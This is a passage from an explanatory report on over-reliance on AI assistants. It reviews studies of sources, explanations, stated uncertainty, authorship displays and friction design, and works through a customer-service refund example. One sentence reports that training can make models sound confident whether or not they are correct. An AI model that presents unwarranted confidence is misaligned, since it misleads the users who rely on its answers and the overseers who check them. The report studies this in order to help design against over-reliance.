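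The adjusted analysis makes the result harder to interpret. In the raw data, the assumptions group judged the AI's work most accurately. After adjusting for the task and participants' traits, its accuracy was the lowest, at 33%, compared with 52% for people without a question. Ghosh and colleagues treat the two analyses as consistent. The adjusted model may have predicted mistakes instead of correct judgements, since it also reverses which tasks were harder. If so, the assumptions group did judge more accurately than people without a question, but otherwise the question may have made judgements less accurate.

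### Sources and explanations

Sources can make an answer easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions, each with an answer said to come from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to real and relevant sources, both, or neither.

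| Answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Minutes, right answer | Minutes, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

Blanchard and colleagues noted in their summary of this experiment that sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, while explanations increased it. With sources, people took about 11 seconds longer when the answer was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the experiment used questions that most people had got wrong without help in a pilot test.

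Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people got the question right 37% of the time when they opened a source and 24% when they didn't. Sources also made people more confident in their own answers, even when the AI was wrong.

These results don't show that designers should remove explanations. If an assistant were right 90% of the time and people agreed with it at the rates in the table, they would get about 74% of questions right with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would give more right answers only if the assistant were wrong more than about 43% of the time. But if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose, sources alone could be better even with a fairly reliable assistant.

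Explanations can also expose a mistake. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with 70% of the contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of the consistent ones. In the customer-service office, a worker handling a complaint about one broken lamp could notice the error in "two lamps at $46 each, so $92", but not in "the full value of your damaged items". Similarly, in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, an explanation helped if it made a mistake easy to see.

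### Stated uncertainty

An assistant can also tell people when to check its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases preceded it. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the gap between the extremes is too large for the small sample to matter much.

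People respond to expressions of doubt, so an assistant that uses them in the wrong places can do a lot of harm. Suppose version D gets the refund wrong in 50 of 1,000 letters and expresses doubt in half of those, but also in 95 of the 950 letters with the right refund. If the worker spends 2 minutes on each of the 120 doubtful letters and catches 80% of the wrong refunds among them, she finds 20 mistakes in 4 hours. Checking every letter with the same care would find 40 but take more than 33 hours. The warnings help her find far more mistakes per hour, but the other 25 wrong refunds carry no warning, and she may trust those letters more because the assistant expressed no doubt.

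Training can make this problem worse. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the people who rate a model's answers during training often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct. The evidence on displaying confidence or uncertainty is also mixed. In the meal experiment, stating the AI's confidence worked no better than an explanation alone. When Villavicencio and colleagues showed the uncertainty of each reasoning step, people searched the web less and were no more accurate.

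### Showing how much of a text came from the AI

A writer may not realise how much of an assistant's text remains in her own. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured the resemblance in four ways: shared words, grammatical structure, meaning and sentiment. The simplest measure, called Jaccard similarity, is

J = (different words that appear in both texts) / (different words that appear in either text)

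Suppose version D writes "We will refund $92 for the broken lamp" and the worker changes the amount to $46. The two sentences contain nine different words and numbers between them and share seven, so J is 0.78. But the version of J that Welzel and Vincent used counts only letters, so it ignores both amounts and J is 1. A worker who corrected the refund would get the same score as one who accepted the sentence unchanged. A worker who rewrote the whole letter but kept the $92 would appear much more independent than either of them.

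Welzel and Vincent use the similarity between a text and the AI's suggestion to measure how much of the suggestion the writer adopted, which they distinguish from over-reliance. In their main experiment, 47 people did two writing tasks about a short story, one with AI help and one without. They compared every text with the AI's suggestion for that task. Texts by people who had never seen the suggestion served as a baseline, since any two texts about the same story share some words.

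When participants judged a character's decision, the AI supplied a complete answer. Seeing it raised word overlap from 0.104 to 0.128, along with the similarity of structure and sentiment. When they rewrote a scene, the AI supplied only an outline, and only the similarity of sentiment clearly rose. This difference may be due to the tasks rather than the kind of help, because no one received an outline for the first task or a complete text for the second. An outline also contains fewer words to borrow.

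Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that displays such scores while a person writes. The writer pastes in any AI text she consulted, and bars at the side show how closely her draft matches it. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. One tried to lower the bars, while another saw them and concluded that they could rely on the AI more. The second reaction is reasonable if the AI's text is good, but it shows that the display doesn't affect everyone the same way. With four users and no comparison group, the trial can't show whether the editor reduces over-reliance. In the customer-service office, the editor could also distract the worker, because she could lower her score by rewording the apology.

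### Transparency without lost benefits

Wickens argues that designers can reduce the harm from automation failures without giving up automation's routine benefits. Making a system do less reduces both the harm and the benefits. Transparency, which he defines as showing what the automation is doing and why, or the raw data it uses, might reduce only the harm, a possibility he calls a "free lunch".

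He supports this with an experiment on 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. An automated aid recommended manoeuvres, such as a climb, to keep aircraft apart. It worked perfectly for several blocks of trials, and then one recommendation would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. The standard radar screen shows aircraft from above, which makes altitude conflicts hard to see. Half the participants also had a side view showing altitudes. This group did slightly better than the others in routine work and much better when the aid first failed.

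The side view also improved situation awareness, which Wickens considers the reason for its success. But awareness improved more while the aid was perfectly reliable than when it was not, so the side view may have succeeded simply because it let the controllers see the second aircraft. Wickens also acknowledges that a full test would include failures of a less automated aid. The extra display has no drawback only if people have time to look at it.

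Unlike most explanations by language models, the side view showed data that the controller could compare with the recommendation. A model's explanation may repeat the mistake in its answer. For version D, the closest equivalent is to show the order itself, with the price of each lamp, next to the refund in the draft. A paragraph from the assistant justifying the refund is a much weaker safeguard.

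### Changing the degree of automation

A designer can also have the assistant do less, as with the hint-giving chatbot that Bastani and colleagues tested. Version D could write the letter but leave the refund amount for the worker to fill in. This helps only if she makes fewer mistakes about refunds than the assistant does.

Adaptive automation changes how much a system does according to the task or the user's state. Anthropic's coding agent does this when it returns to manual approval after a series of blocked actions. Buçinca and colleagues proposed, but did not test, an adaptive form of forcing in which a system would interrupt people only when it predicted that doing so would improve their decision. To predict this, the system would need to account for how uncertain the AI is and how willing the person is to make an effort.

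Adapting to the user's state is harder because the system has to measure that state. Vasta and Biondi point out that a driver's slow reaction can be a sign of too much work or too little. A car would have to take over more of the driving in the first case and give some back in the second.

People also want different amounts of help at different stages of a task. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, reviewed 109 papers and interviewed 15 writers. Writers who care most about content, such as academics, wanted to keep control of planning, while those who care most about form, such as creative writers, wanted to control wording and revision. An assistant that reduced its help at the same stage for everyone would therefore annoy some of them. However, a writer may prefer to keep control of a stage at which she makes more mistakes than the assistant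 does.

### Many small checks or one important decision

A shop could add friction by making the worker confirm each of the letter's eight factual statements. It could instead ask her for one decision that takes more thought, such as entering the correct refund before the draft appears. The software would then warn her if her amount differed from the one in version D.

In the broken lamp example, the second design would probably catch the error. She would open the order, enter $46 and see that the draft says $92. With the first design, "Refund: $92" would be one of eight boxes to tick, and she might tick it as automatically as the rest. Expressions of uncertainty would not have helped, because the assistant gave the wrong amount without any sign of doubt.

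The table compares four designs over 1,000 letters, 50 of which contain a wrong refund. Each mistake the worker catches saves an hour. The times and catch rates are invented, and the low catch rate for ticking boxes assumes that people treat the boxes much as Anthropic's paid testers treated permission prompts.

| Design | Extra time | Hours spent | Mistakes caught (hours saved) | Net hours saved |
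|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick eight statements | 40 seconds per letter | 11.1 | 10 | −1.1 |
| Show the order beside the draft | 10 seconds per letter | 2.8 | 20 | 17.2 |
| Enter the refund first | 1 minute per letter | 16.7 | 40 | 23.3 |
| Enter the refund first, only for orders with several items | 1 minute for 300 letters | 5.0 | 32 | 27.0 |

On these assumptions, ticking boxes wastes time, and the best option is to ask for the refund only when an order has several items. That rule would have covered the broken lamp, since the customer had ordered two. But the bottom row is based on the assumption that 80% of wrong refunds involve such orders. If the share were below about 71%, asking every time would work better.

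The benefit of entering the refund first also depends on what the worker does when her amount differs from the draft's. In the meal experiment, people often followed wrong advice even with forcing. If she accepted the draft's amount so often that she caught only 25 mistakes, the net saving would fall to 8.3 hours, and showing her the order would be better. She would probably accept wrong amounts less often than those participants accepted wrong advice, because a price on an order is much easier to verify than the carbohydrate in a photograph.

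Asking for fewer decisions doesn't help if each one covers too much. If the assistant asks "Approve this letter?", the user can easily miss the refund among the apology and the delivery details. A short plan that lists the refund separately is better, although participants in the study by He and colleagues often trusted flawed plans. Version E also has to ask before it sends the letter. The shop could let it send ordinary replies and hold only those that promise money, with the complaint, the price and the refund on one screen.

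Any of these designs may become less effective as people get used to it. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the experiment on plans about an hour, but a worker would see the same question for months. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start. A worker who has to enter the refund for every letter may begin to copy the first price she sees, which is another reason for the shop to ask only when an order is likely to cause a mistake.
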